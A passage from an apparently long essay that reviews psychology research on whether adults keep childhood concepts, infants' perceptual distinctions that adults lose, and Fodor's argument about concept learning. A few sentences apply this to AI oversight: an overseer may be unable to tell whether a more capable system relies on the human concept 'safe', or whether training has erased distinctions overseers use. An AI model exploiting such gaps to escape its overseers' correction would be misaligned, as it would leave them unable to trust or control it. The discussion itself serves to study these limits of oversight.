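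Older people answer everything more slowly, which lengthens any difference between two of their response times. But their delay on counterintuitive statements was also proportionally longer, at about 16 per cent of the time they took over intuitive ones, against 10 per cent for the students. Fractions contributed a lot to this, as the older adults needed an extra 2.11 seconds for counterintuitive statements about them, perhaps because they were out of practice at school arithmetic. The study therefore gives good reason to think the delay persists over four decades, but weaker reason to think it grows.

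Ten of the older adults were science professors. They made fewer mistakes than the others, and their accuracy fell by 9 points on counterintuitive statements, compared with 13 for humanities professors and 20 for people who were not professors. Their delay was 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.82 for humanities professors and 0.72 for non-professors. Shtulman and Harrington treat the three delays as comparable because the differences were not statistically significant. But with only ten scientists, the study could easily have missed a real benefit of scientific training.

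### Biologists and physicists

Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009), in *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, asked people to decide as fast as possible whether various things were alive. Undergraduates were slower and less accurate with plants than with animals. They also had more trouble with nonliving things that move, such as rivers and comets, than with things like brooms and towels. University biology professors showed the same pattern, but the gap between plants and animals was significantly smaller for them.

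In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Kelemen, Rottman and Seston studied purpose-based explanations, such as the claim that moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion. Young children readily accept such explanations, but scientists reject them. According to Bostonia's *The Natural Design Default* (2013), the 80 participants worked at universities such as Harvard, Yale and MIT, and only some had to answer under time pressure. Those who did were more inclined to accept the explanations.

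Shtulman and Lombrozo point out that adults in a hurry are better at rejecting false mechanical explanations than false purpose-based ones, so haste does not just make people agree with everything. One such mechanical explanation is that zebras have black stripes because they eat coal. Scientific training seemed to give no special protection against accepting purpose-based explanations. In a follow-up that The Psychologist described, humanities academics accepted fewer of these than college students did, and no more than physical scientists did.

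Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, caution that a physicist who works on string theory may think about moss no more often than anyone else, and that a biologist who studies reactions inside cells may rarely consider whether plants are alive. The studies of all three groups show that childhood ideas can affect people with a great deal of scientific education, but few of the questions came from the experts' daily work.

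### What a slow answer can show

A delay is only indirect evidence that an old theory survives, because it could have other causes. Shtulman and Valcarcel balanced the length and complexity of the two kinds of statement, so awkward wording can't explain the overall result. A few items are still debatable. For example, they counted "Being cold can make a person sick" as false, but a careful reader might think of hypothermia and pause.

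Familiar word pairings are harder to rule out as an explanation. People often hear "alive" in connection with animals and seldom with moss, so they might be slow to confirm "moss is alive" even if they had no rival theory of life. Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, tested this with 134 students and a new set of statements about life and matter. Everyone was right that crocodiles are alive and tables aren't, but only 88 per cent were right about grass and 77 per cent about fire. Shtulman and Legare measured how often each statement's subject and predicate occur together in a large database of published documents. They also had students rate how well each subject fits the childhood theory, which for life meant whether it moves on its own, has goals and senses its surroundings.

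The ratings accounted for 35 per cent of the variation in accuracy between statements and 26 per cent of the variation in speed. Word pairings accounted for 10 per cent of the variation in accuracy and 5 per cent in speed. Shtulman and Legare acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours the ratings, because these came from the same students who judged the statements, while the word pairings came from documents by many writers at different times.

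The ratings may also measure typicality rather than an old theory. People are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is, because penguins are less typical birds. Few people ever had a theory on which penguins weren't birds. Moss is an atypical living thing, and a river resembles living things more than a table does. Typicality could therefore produce the delays for both plants and rivers, even in someone who had kept nothing of the preschooler's concept.

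Typicality doesn't explain the delays on fractions so easily, but adults probably hesitate over whether 1/13 is greater than 1/30 because 13 is less than 30. That interference would come from their knowledge of whole numbers, which is correct and which they use every day. Fractions produced the longest delays in both studies, but those delays may show only that two concepts in current use can interfere with each other.

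People may instead have trouble with counterintuitive science because they learn it less thoroughly. According to Scientific American, though, the students with the best overall scores in the 2012 study were especially slow on counterintuitive statements. But Shtulman and Legare found that students who had taken more science courses were slightly faster on such statements, and the biology professors had less trouble with plants than undergraduates did. Expertise seems to reduce the interference at least sometimes.

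Shtulman and Young tried to help students judge counterintuitive statements as accurately and quickly as intuitive ones. In their first experiment, 100 students saw pictures between the statements. Before judging whether something has weight, for example, some saw diagrams of forces and others saw barbells and scales. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high with scientific pictures as with everyday pictures or none, but students were no faster overall. In the second experiment, 138 students took a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter, which explained the science and corrected common misconceptions. In the subject they had just studied, the accuracy gap between intuitive and counterintuitive statements fell from 10 points to 4. The extra time they took on counterintuitive statements fell slightly, from 0.14 to 0.10 seconds, but it fell as much in the subject they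 had not studied, so the cause was probably practice at the task.

Shtulman and Young conclude that context and teaching help people choose the scientific answer but can't stop the intuitive one from coming to mind. This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that the students had merely forgotten some science. But typicality would also explain the result, since a tutorial can teach someone that algae are alive without making algae a typical living thing. The tutorial also lasted only seven minutes, which is a short time to undo a lifelong habit.

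### Evidence that does not depend on speed

Some people give childlike answers even when they have plenty of time to answer. In research that Shtulman and Harrington review, Deborah Zaitchik and Gregg Solomon asked patients with Alzheimer's disease what it means to be alive. The patients were more likely to mention movement than eating, breathing or growing. They tended to judge the sun and the wind alive, but not flowers and trees, while healthy people of the same age gave the usual adult answers. The patients did well on equally demanding questions about physical objects, so a general decline in reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

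Typicality alone seems unlikely to lead someone to define life by movement. The obvious interpretation is that the disease damaged the patients' later theory and exposed the earlier one. But they may instead have lost their knowledge of biology and worked out an answer from what they could see, as they had as children. In that case, they would have rebuilt the childhood theory rather than kept it.

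*The coexistence claim and its possible implications for success in teaching* (Potvin, 2017) cites brain imaging, alongside response times, as evidence that people hold several conceptions at once. When physics experts evaluate electric circuits that look right but could not work, they show extra activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that researchers associate with detecting errors and conflict. The activity suggests that something conflicts with the correct answer, but doesn't identify it as a theory from childhood.

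### Surviving beliefs and surviving concepts

Even if an old idea survives, it may be a belief rather than a concept. A child who thinks the sun circles the Earth can mean the same thing by "circles" as an adult does. Adults who hesitate over whether the Earth orbits the sun may have kept the child's belief, or may just be influenced by seeing the sun cross the sky. Neither would show that they had kept a concept that adult astronomy lacks.

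"Weight" is a better candidate. Shtulman and Young suggest that "clouds have weight" brings to mind both the scientific sense of weight, which applies to everything material, and weight as heft, which does not apply to clouds. People might then hesitate partly because they are deciding which sense is meant. Shtulman and Legare doubt that this explains the delays, since trained people and scientists show them too. Even if it did, the two concepts would still coexist, because a person can only choose between two senses of a word if they have both.

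The merged concept of weight and density is harder to find in adults. Shtulman and Young describe experiments where adults judged which of two balls was more likely to float. They easily chose a wooden ball over a lead one of the same size, but took longer when the wooden ball was large and the lead ball small. The delay might mean that they still have a merged concept, but it might equally mean that they have separate concepts and a lingering belief that big things sink.

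It is also unclear whether what survives is a theory. Shtulman and Harrington argue that it is, for two reasons. In every domain, at least four of the five concepts produced a delay, and it would be odd to call scientists' beliefs fragmented. The first reason is weak, since five unconnected intuitions could each cause a delay. In the second, they underestimate diSessa's "knowledge in pieces" account, in which experts keep most of their early intuitions and so should hesitate when a question triggers the wrong one.

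### Core cognition

Few researchers dispute that adults keep some of their early concepts. Core cognition, or core knowledge, consists of early systems that turn what we perceive into basic concepts such as *object*, *number* and *agent*. Carey and Spelke hold that these systems are innate and keep working throughout life. The object system produces the expectations about physical things that adults share with infants. The number system lets people judge roughly which of two crowds is bigger without counting. The agent system picks out things that act on their own and pursue goals.

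Core cognition suggests another explanation for the biology professors' trouble with plants. Preschoolers' idea of life is close to the idea of an agent, and adults need to recognise agents all the time. The professors' delay could come from the core system for recognising agents, which responds to a shark but not an orchid, rather than from the preschooler's concept of *alive*, which the child built later and linked to a peculiar concept of *dead*.

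Shtulman and Lombrozo doubt that core cognition could preserve intuitive theories in general. People's intuitive theories of the seasons or of evolution depend on ideas such as *planet* and *species*, which newborns do not have. Children have to construct these theories, just as scientists do theirs.

Their preferred explanation is that old theories last because they remain useful. Many people think of a thermostat as a kind of valve that lets in more heat at a higher setting. This theory is good enough for keeping a house warm, and sometimes works better than the correct theory applied without allowing for draughts, but an engineer repairing the system would need a better one. Everyday language also helps preserve old theories, because people go on talking about sunrises and warm coats although the sun does not rise and coats do not produce heat.

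### What adults rely on

A concept can influence someone's judgement without that person being able to consult it. If a childhood concept still slows an adult down, some trace of it remains, but these studies don't show that adults can recover the concept, because none of them asked adults to predict a child's answers. Psychologists misunderstood children's use of "alive" for a long time, even though they presumably had the same traces as everyone else.

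Whether people use a concept depends on the situation. Physical scientists explicitly reject purpose-based explanations when given time, according to Boston University's *Even Scientists Look for Purpose in Nature, BU Psychologist Concludes*. Their quick answers are therefore poor evidence of what they would rely on in their research. Even hurried students mostly give the scientific answer, and in Shtulman and Young's first experiment they got 86 per cent of the statements right. At home, the same people may reasonably control the heating using a theory they would reject in an exam.

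Childhood inferences that survive into adulthood can still be false. An adult who still associates life with movement, for example, may wrongly say that coral is not alive.

If an overseer found that the human concept "safe" influenced a more capable system's quick answers, the overseer still would not know whether the system relied on that concept when it planned carefully.

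## Distinctions that infants and children make and adults miss

Adults keep traces of many childhood ideas, but young infants can tell apart some sounds and images that most adults can't. This is direct evidence that a mature mind doesn't contain everything the immature one had.

### Speech sounds and faces

Hindi has two consonants that both sound like "t" to an English speaker, and Thompson, a Salish language of British Columbia, has two that both sound like "k". Werker and Tees (1984), in *Cross-language speech perception*, tested whether infants from English-speaking homes could hear these differences. A loudspeaker repeated one consonant, and whenever the consonant changed, a toy animal lit up nearby. The infants soon learned to turn towards the toy when they heard a change. To pass, an infant had to catch eight changes out of ten. A failure counted only if the infant could distinguish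 the English sounds "ba" and "da" both before and after the test, which ruled out boredom or discomfort as the cause. The table shows how many infants passed.

| Age | Hindi consonants | Thompson consonants |
|---|---|---|
| 6–8 months | 11 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| 8–10 months | 8 of 12 | 8 of 14 |
| 10–12 months | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

All five Thompson-speaking adults passed the Thompson test, but only three of ten English-speaking adults did. Many of the oldest infants dropped out, often because they wanted to go to the toy, so Werker and Tees also followed six cooperative infants over time. All six passed both foreign tests at six to eight months, and none passed either at ten to twelve months. Three infants of eleven to twelve months from Hindi- or Thompson-speaking homes could still hear the contrast in their own language, so age alone doesn't explain the decline.

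Several teams have replicated the result with other consonants, according to *The perception of speech modulation cues in lexical tones*, and infants get better at distinguishing their native contrasts over the same months. Recent evidence is less consistent. In *Facial affect and arousal as a complement to gaze measures* (2025), infants of nine and twelve months distinguished a native contrast, but their discrimination of a foreign one was not statistically significant. A group of six-month-olds did not distinguish even the native contrast, so these data don't show an early ability that later disappeared. *Perceptual Reorganization of Lexical Tones* reports that German infants got worse at distinguishing a tone language's pitch patterns between six and nine months, then recovered by 18 months. The decline appeared with only one of two testing procedures.

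Something similar seemed to happen with faces. Pascalis, de Haan and Nelson (2002), in *Is face processing species-specific during the first year of life?*, showed people a face and then the same face beside a new one. Anyone who looks longer at the new face must be able to tell the two apart. According to Science News' *Baby Facial*, the participants were 30 six-month-olds, 30 nine-month-olds and 11 adults. All three groups looked longer at new human faces, but only the six-month-olds looked longer at new monkey faces. When people become less sensitive to differences they rarely encounter, psychologists call it perceptual narrowing.

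The adult half of this finding has not held up well. The original null result came from 11 adults, too few to rule out a modest ability. Sorcinelli and Vouloumanos (2018), in *Is Visual Perceptual Narrowing an Obligatory Developmental Process?*, repeated the experiment with the original pictures and 24 students. The students looked at the new monkey face for 2.29 seconds on average and at the familiar one for 1.87, a clear difference. A second experiment, with 22 adults and another species of monkey, gave the same result. Adults were quicker to pick out a new human face, so Sorcinelli and Vouloumanos describe narrowing as refinement rather than loss. Simpson (2011) found that adults and infants of four to six months could tell sheep apart, while infants of nine to eleven months showed no sign of it, so an ability that is missing at ten months can evidently be present in adults.

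### Tight and loose fit

English speakers say that a ring goes *on* a finger and a book goes *in* a box. Korean speakers use one verb, *kkita*, for anything that fits together tightly, such as a ring on a pole or a book in a fitted cover, and other verbs for looser fits. Hespos and Spelke (2004), in *Conceptual precursors to language*, tested whether infants who hear only English notice the difference between tight and loose fits before they can talk. They showed five-month-olds cylinders going into or onto containers, all with the same kind of fit, until the infants got bored. When the fit changed from tight to loose, or the reverse, the infants became interested again. American college students did not notice the change, according to the Harvard Gazette article *Which comes first, language or thought?* (2004), which concluded that people lose this sensitivity as they grow up.

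McDonough, Choi and Mandler (2003), in *Understanding spatial relations*, had reached a more cautious conclusion with older infants. They showed videos of tight or loose containment using objects of many shapes, sizes and textures. Infants of 9 to 14 months and Korean-speaking adults distinguished the two relations, but English-speaking adults did not. McDonough and colleagues assumed that English speakers know what "tight" and "loose" mean, so they inferred only that the difference becomes less salient to people whose language doesn't regularly mark it.

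Later work supports them. In *‘Tight-fitting’ vs. ‘Loose-fitting’ as a visual primitive for event perception*, Ji and Scholl (2026) showed English speakers pairs of animations of a cylinder moving into a container and asked whether the two were identical. People were much better at noticing a change from tight to loose than a change between two tight fits, even though the second change was physically larger. The advantage vanished when the cylinder passed behind the container, where fit makes no difference. So adult vision still registers the distinction, but how readily it attracts attention may vary with language. *Linguistic Skill and Stimulus-Driven Attention* describes an experiment in which one loosely fitting object among several tight ones distracted Korean speakers, but not German speakers, from a search for a colour.

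### Seeing the light or the surface

A photograph of a shiny kettle changes a good deal when the lamp moves, but adults see the same shiny kettle and hardly notice. *Pre-constancy Vision in Infants* (Yang, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2015) describes how this develops, based on how long 42 infants aged three to eight months looked at computer-generated pictures of objects. Scientific American's *What Little Babies See That You No Longer Can* reproduces three of these pictures, each showing a snail. Two of the snails are glossy, and adults see them as nearly identical. The third is matte. Pixel by pixel, though, one of the glossy snails is closer to the matte one than to the other glossy one.

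Infants of three to four months noticed a change in lighting but not a change from glossy to matte. By seven to eight months they noticed the change in gloss but no longer noticed the change in lighting. Infants between those ages had trouble with both. The study was small, with 42 infants in three age groups, but fussiness or inattention among the older infants does not easily explain the result, since they did better than the youngest at one task and worse at the other.

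Isamu Motoyoshi, one of the researchers, explains the loss as part of learning to see that a surface is the same under different lights, which requires disregarding whatever the light contributes to the image. Similarly, a listener who wants to recognise a word from many speakers has to treat many different sounds as the same, and Werker and Tees suggest that dropping unneeded boundaries between sounds helps infants learn their own language. In both cases, infants become more capable partly by learning to ignore differences that are not useful in their surroundings.

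However, gaining one ability doesn't always require losing another. A child who grows up with both Hindi and English can keep the sound contrasts of both. Some apparent losses may also be improvements on what is familiar, with no decline on what is unfamiliar. Chien, Wang and Huang (2016), in *Developing the Own-Race Advantage in 4-, 6-, and 9-Month-Old Taiwanese Infants*, found that four-month-olds could already tell Taiwanese faces apart but not Caucasian or Filipino ones. These infants had no broad early ability to lose, and Chien and colleagues propose that infants just get better at telling apart the faces they see most.

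The worry for an overseer is that training could tune an AI system in the same way. If a distinction that people care about never affects the system's score, training does nothing to preserve it. Some strong game-playing systems do lack a concept that weaker players have.

### What children notice and adults overlook

Older children sometimes outdo adults too. An adult who has to watch the red shapes in a picture may miss a change in a green one, while a young child may notice it because they are bad at ignoring the green shapes. *Children exhibit superior memory for attended but outdated information compared to adults* (2024) notes that children often do better than adults with information that is irrelevant to the task. As its title indicates, they also have better memory for information they paid attention to but no longer need.

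Children do not generally notice more than adults do. Psychologists test whether people busy with one task notice something unexpected. In *I can see clearly now*, 15 of 16 adults noticed it during an easy task, but only 6 of 20 children aged 7 and 8 did. During a harder task, 12 of 16 adults and 1 of 20 children noticed it. *Sustained Inattentional Blindness Does Not Always Decrease With Age* found no difference between adults and children aged 7 to 14. Filtering out less may benefit children only when the main task leaves them some attention to spare.

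Children can also be better than adults at learning unusual causal rules, such as that a machine lights up only when two particular blocks are on it together. Adults tend to assume that each block either works on its own or doesn't. Alison Gopnik and colleagues found in 2017 that younger children did better than adolescents and adults on a problem about physical causes. According to *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility*, the children were more likely to try different strategies, while older participants stayed with a familiar one. *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures* (2026) describes a later study by Emily Liquin and Gopnik in which settling for the obvious answer led people to a wrong conclusion. Preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true rule better.

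Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, argues that a long, protected childhood evolved to let people search broadly through possible explanations before they have to act on what they know. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (2025), however, cites findings that older children explore more widely than younger ones, who tend to repeat themselves. Even where children do outperform adults, the adults still have the concept they need. Anyone can understand a rule that requires two blocks at once, and the adults were only slower to consider it.

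### Loss or disuse

A distinction is lost if nothing in a person's mind now differs between the two cases, and in disuse if the person still registers the difference but doesn't rely on it. The adults' trouble with causal rules comes from disuse. Judging by the later experiments, so does their apparent blindness to fit and to the differences between monkey faces.

Speech is harder to classify. Japanese has no contrast between "r" and "l", and adult Japanese speakers have great trouble hearing it in English. *The effects of high versus low talker variability and individual aptitude* describes two attempts to teach them. In the first, people practised on computer-generated sounds between "rock" and "lock", and improved on artificial sounds but not on naturally spoken words. In the second, they practised on natural recordings of six speakers, and could then hear the difference in new words from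 new speakers. A review, *Embodied Speech* (2026), confirms that varied training has repeatedly helped people learn foreign sounds, though learners who start with poor perception can do worse with it. In one careful replication of the "r" and "l" work, trainees improved, and the improvement carried over to new speakers even if they had practised with only one speaker.

Since training can teach adults to hear the difference, information about it must still reach the brain. But this doesn't show whether training revived the infant's ability or built a new one. A revived ability should return faster than a new one could be learned, but this is difficult to check because nearly everyone had the original ability as an infant.

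The closest available test compares people who heard a language in infancy with people who didn't. *Early development of abstract language knowledge* reports that students of Hindi who had heard it only as infants distinguished its consonants better than their classmates, but Korean-born adoptees who had studied Korean for about two years had no advantage. *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees* examined people born in China whom Swedish families had adopted at about 18 months. These adoptees had almost no exposure to Chinese for more than 15 years, but their brains still responded more strongly to a contrast between Mandarin tones than to one between Swedish vowels. Native Chinese speakers showed the same pattern and native Swedes did not. These studies show that early experience can leave lasting traces, but not that a person who never heard Hindi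 keeps a six-month-old's ability to tell its consonants apart.

Lighting is the best candidate for a distinction that adults really lose. To find out which two snail images are most alike, an adult has to measure the pixels, much as the mind that tracked only density had to weigh the block. But Yang and colleagues describe the changes as "not salient for adults", which is weaker than saying that adults can't see them.

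### Perceptual distinctions and concepts

A critic can accept all these findings and still deny that adults lose any concepts, because a concept has to support inferences. An infant who hears two kinds of "k" can sort the sounds, but she can infer nothing from the difference except in the laboratory, where one of them predicts a dancing toy. The lighting case is even weaker evidence of a lost concept. Yang and colleagues suggest that young infants respond directly to local image features, which would mean they have no concept of lighting. Looking times can't settle what an infant understands, as the psychologist Jerome Kagan warned when Science News asked him about the monkey-face findings.

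The case for calling fit a concept is much stronger. Whether a ring is tight determines whether it will fall off, and Hespos and Spelke link infants' sensitivity to fit with infants' understanding of how objects behave, which is part of core cognition. McDonough and colleagues varied their objects so that infants could not succeed by matching appearances. It is less certain that infants make the same distinction as Korean speakers. Chang, Choi and Ko (2015) found in *Why loose rings can be tight* that Korean speakers choose a verb partly by what they know about the particular objects, and that some adults did not use abstract visual cues about fit at all.

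The distinctions that adults most plausibly lose are therefore the least like concepts, and adults keep the one that is most like a concept. This makes infancy a weak precedent for a stronger mind lacking a weaker mind's concept. But losing a perceptual distinction can still prevent someone from applying a concept they have. An English speaker may understand what two Hindi words mean but be unable to hear which one someone has said. An AI system could likewise have the concept "safe" but misapply it because it no longer registers the details its overseers use to tell safe cases from unsafe ones.

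## How a learner can acquire concepts it could not express before

A weaker mind can also come to share a stronger mind's concepts by learning them. Children learn many adult concepts, often with years of help. But the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning can never give anyone a concept they had no means of expressing before. If he is right, a teacher can only point learners to ideas they could already have put together for themselves. An overseer who had no means of expressing a concept would then be unable to learn it, however well an AI system explained it.

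### Fodor's argument

In a typical experiment on concept learning, people see coloured shapes and find out which ones are "daxes". Suppose a dax is anything small or red. A learner might guess that daxes are red, then that they are small and round, and drop each guess that doesn't fit until "small or red" is left. In 1975 Fodor asked where the winning guess comes from. The learner must have built it from *small*, *red* and *or*, which they already had. The experiment taught them that "dax" stands for this combination, but it didn't add to what they could think. Fodor used the same argument against Piaget in a debate published in 1980. It runs roughly as follows:

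1. To learn a concept, a person forms hypotheses about what it applies to and tests them against evidence.
2. A person can test only those hypotheses that they can already express in thought.
3. The correct hypothesis must contain something with the same meaning as the concept.
4. So anyone who can test the correct hypothesis can already express the concept.
5. Anyone who can't express the concept can't test the correct hypothesis, and so can't learn the concept.
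6. Learning therefore never increases what a mind can express.

Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, explain why this argument also applies to modern theories of learning. A statistical learner shifts its confidence from some hypotheses to others, but all of them have to be available from the start. Training a neural network changes its weights, but not which weight settings are possible. Similarly, no Python program can let Python express something it could not express before. Fodor allowed that people might gain concepts in other ways, such as through maturation or even a bump on the head. He didn't count these as learning, because the experience gives the person no reason to arrive at that concept rather than another.

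Fodor went further in 1981, arguing that hardly any everyday concepts can be defined in simpler terms, so nearly all of them, including *carburettor*, must be innate. He added that he was not convinced himself. By 2008 he thought the whole idea of learning a concept was confused.

Some critics reject the first step because people learn to shoot a free throw or avoid a food without testing hypotheses. These critics then need to explain how someone could learn a concept this way. Rule and Piantadosi think some of these replies are promising, but find that most apply only to particular kinds of concept.

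### Learning to count

Carey agrees that learning involves testing hypotheses, but denies that the learner must be able to state the right one at the outset. She calls her alternative Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The learner starts with placeholders, which are words or other symbols that the learner can use without understanding them. At first, placeholders get their meaning only from how they relate to one another. The learner then connects them to familiar things through analogies, thought experiments and generalisations from examples.

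Carey's main example is counting. She credits young children with the ability to keep track of up to three or four separate objects, to estimate the size of a larger collection, and to learn grammatical distinctions such as singular and plural. Their estimates are too rough to tell ten from eleven, and none of these abilities lets a child think of exactly ten things.

Soon after their second birthday, middle-class American children can recite the first few number words while pointing to objects. But to them "one, two, three, four" has no more numerical meaning than "a, b, c, d". They take another year and a half to two years to learn what counting is for. They are first one-knowers, who understand "one" and take every other number word to mean more than one. Some seven to nine months later they become two-knowers, who also understand "two" but still treat "three" and "six" alike. They then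 learn "three" and, later, "four". A two-knower who can recite well past six still can't hand over six objects on request. Children who are two-knowers on one test are also two-knowers on tests that make quite different demands, so the design of any one test is unlikely to explain their difficulty.

Carey suggests that a child learns "two" by storing a mental model of a pair and applying the word to any collection whose members match the model one to one. This works only up to about four, the most objects a child can track at once. The child then notices that these words begin the counting list they already recite, and that each step along the list, such as from "two" to "three", goes with one more object. The child concludes that this holds for the rest of the list, so "five" means one more than four, and so on. They now have an exact meaning for "seven", which none of their earlier abilities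 could have given them.

The count list matters because it continues past four, with a separate word for each exact number. Carey notes that people without a count list or a system of tallies, such as the Pirahã of the Amazon, do not construct the whole numbers. She allows that someone might construct them without such symbols, but doubts that it happens.

### Twins who count differently

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, object that this account assumes part of what it is meant to explain. They imagine twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite up to "nine" and know what the first three words mean. Both conclude that each word means one more than the word before it. Fran goes on to learn the usual words, but Jan's parent teaches her that "none" comes after "nine" and that the list then starts again. Jan therefore says "none" for ten cookies and "one" for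 eleven or twenty-one.

Jan always follows the rule, moving to the next word whenever someone adds a cookie. But her ten numbers form a circle, while the natural numbers have a beginning and no end. Rips and colleagues conclude that the rule alone doesn't give a child the concept of natural number. Fran acquires the concept only because she also learns how the list continues, and Carey's account doesn't explain how she learns that.

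One could reply that Jan has changed the meaning of "one", which used to exclude eleven. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2008), in *Do children learn the integers by induction?*, therefore give Jan a list in which "one" to "nine" permanently keep their ordinary meanings and only the words from "ten" to "nineteen" repeat. She still follows the rule but lacks the concept of the natural numbers. They also quote an interview with a real six-year-old who thought numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then start again at zero. When the interviewer suggested a million one hundred, the child answered, "I wish there was a million and one hundred, but there isn't."

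Carey's 2011 position is modest enough to avoid much of this objection. She claims that the child grasps how each number leads to the next only as far as their own list goes, and that the full concept of natural number takes many further episodes of bootstrapping. She therefore has no explanation, at this stage, of how children learn that numbers never end. But the objection doesn't affect her explanation of how they get an exact concept of seven, which even Jan has in the 2008 version of the story.

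Rips and Susan Hespos raised a more general problem in a commentary on Carey's book. If bootstrapping is a definite procedure for turning old concepts into new ones, why can't the same procedure translate between them? Carey replies that building a language is different from translating into one. To translate "seven" for a two-knower, we would have to express it in concepts the two-knower already has, and none of them is adequate. Bootstrapping can still produce the new concept because it also uses material from outside those concepts, such as the count list.

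This is a good answer about translation, but it doesn't resolve Fodor's challenge. The philosopher Georges Rey argued in 2014 that children who can construct number concepts must have had the raw ability to express them all along. Rule and Piantadosi point out that whether bootstrapping creates anything new depends on which analogies the child could already draw, and Carey doesn't specify these.

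### Limits on memory and time

Rule and Piantadosi agree with Fodor that learning can't add to what a mind can express in theory, but they think the reason for this makes it unimportant. A Turing-universal system can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Even very simple systems can be universal. Rule 110, for example, consists of a row of black and white squares and eight rules for recolouring each square according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are universal too, and that concepts are computations. If so, a mind with unlimited time and memory could already express every possible concept, so nothing, including learning, could add more.

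Rule and Piantadosi's evidence is that people can learn universal systems and reason about how they behave. This is the weakest part of their argument. Someone who works through Rule 110 on paper relies on the paper for memory, and can apply all eight rules without knowing what the pattern computes. They mean that people can construct and analyse practically any computation as well as carry it out, which is much harder to show. The difference matters because an overseer could in principle work through an AI model's arithmetic by hand and learn nothing about its concepts.

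Real minds have limited time and memory. Fodor set these limits aside as theoretically uninteresting, and Rule and Piantadosi consider this a mistake. They imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, and so can't form a concept that requires six basic symbols. But if it combines three of them and names the result, then does the same with the other three, it can form the concept by combining the two names. Psychologists call this chunking. With five names that each stand for five basic symbols, the mind can form a concept that requires 25 of them, and another level of naming raises this to 125.

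Chunking lets a limited mind form concepts that it could not form before. A pupil who has learned to think of density as a single quantity can ask how it changes when a metal is heated. Without that concept, the pupil would have to keep weight, volume and the relation between them in mind while thinking about the heat. A mind without limits would gain nothing from chunking, since it could have handled all the symbols at once.

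Rule and Piantadosi also respond to Fodor's point that few concepts can be defined in terms of others. A letter stored on a computer consists of bits, not smaller letters. Concepts could likewise consist of simpler computations that are not concepts themselves. A learner could then build a hypothesis from these parts and test it without already using the concept.

### Theories as small programming languages

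Children sometimes need a whole new kind of statement, not just one more concept. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to describe this precisely. It compares a theory of mind, which people use to reason about others' beliefs and desires, to a domain-specific programming language. Such a language is small and has its own vocabulary for one kind of job, as SQL has for searching databases.

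The proposal's example is memo, a programming language that researchers use to model how people think about one another. It has special terms such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". On this view, thinking about a social situation is like writing a short program in memo. A few terms can cover an unlimited range of situations because they can be nested, as in "Alice knows that Bob wants to leave".

In this picture, a child can apply a theory to new situations without changing it, but can extend the theory only by changing the language. Chandra and colleagues use a variant of memo to represent the theory of a three-year-old who can't yet represent false beliefs. This child can't express the thought that Alice thinks the biscuits are in the tin when they are really in the cupboard. To express it, the child needs a new construct in the language or a new meaning for an old one, so writing more programs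 in the same language won't help.

Programmers often build a domain-specific language inside a general-purpose one such as Python. If minds do something similar, Carey and Fodor could both be partly right. The new construct would let the child express thoughts about other people that their earlier theory could not, even though it was always definable in a more general underlying language. But this is a proposal about how to formalise theories. Even if memo and its variant perfectly predicted the answers of adults and children, that would not show that human minds contain such languages.

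### Having a concept by degrees

Fodor's argument treats a concept as something a person either has or lacks. Rule and Piantadosi suggest measuring the degree to which a person has it. Let *T* be the total information needed to specify a concept, and *R* the information a learner still needs from outside to pick it out. The degree to which the learner possesses the concept is *T* − *R*.

They illustrate this with word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*. The text has about 489,000 characters, and because English is partly predictable, they estimate its information content at 587,000 bits. With an ordinary word processor, the typist has to supply nearly all of this. Another version has an unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters, so the user has to supply only their order. There are 19! (19 × 18 × ... × 1) possible orders, so choosing the right one takes log₂ 19!,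 or about 57 bits.

| Program | Bits the user must supply (*R*) | Share of the text possessed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 | almost none |
| A button for each of 4,850 sentences | about 52,400 | 91% |
| A button for each of 19 chapters | 57 | over 99.9% |
| One button for the whole book | almost none | almost all |

(Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94 per cent for the version with sentence buttons, but they seem to have used a natural logarithm there. The table uses base 2, as they did for the chapters.)

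All four programs have a keyboard and can produce any text, so in theory they have the same expressive power, but they differ in how much of this particular book they already contain. Learning can change a person in a similar way. If a learner gives a hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,024, it takes 10 bits to pick it out from the alternatives. If evidence raises the probability to 1 in 2, it takes one bit. Fodor dismissed this as a mere change of belief, but it also brings the learner closer to having the concept.

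*R* can even be larger than *T*, which Rule and Piantadosi call "anti-possession". They suggest that relativity may be harder to learn than its content requires, because people tend to think of time and space in Newtonian terms. Anti-possession could also describe the case of Carey's daughter Eliza, who fitted a correct explanation of death into the concept that had confused her.

Fodor might reply that Rule and Piantadosi have changed the subject. By their measure, any drop in *R* counts as acquiring part of a concept, so remembering a friend's new nickname and learning to distinguish weight from density differ only in degree. The measure is also hard to apply, because nobody knows, for example, which computation makes up a person's concept of justice, or how long its shortest description would be.

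### Concepts too large for the learner

This account also suggests that when a concept is too big for a learner's mind, chunking reduces how much the learner has to keep in mind at once, but not how much they have to learn in total. The program with chapter buttons needs only 57 bits from its user because a programmer has already put the chapters into it. A learner who starts with just the keyboard has to take in the other half a million bits at some point. No teacher can reduce the time this takes below *R* divided by the rate at which the learner absorbs information.

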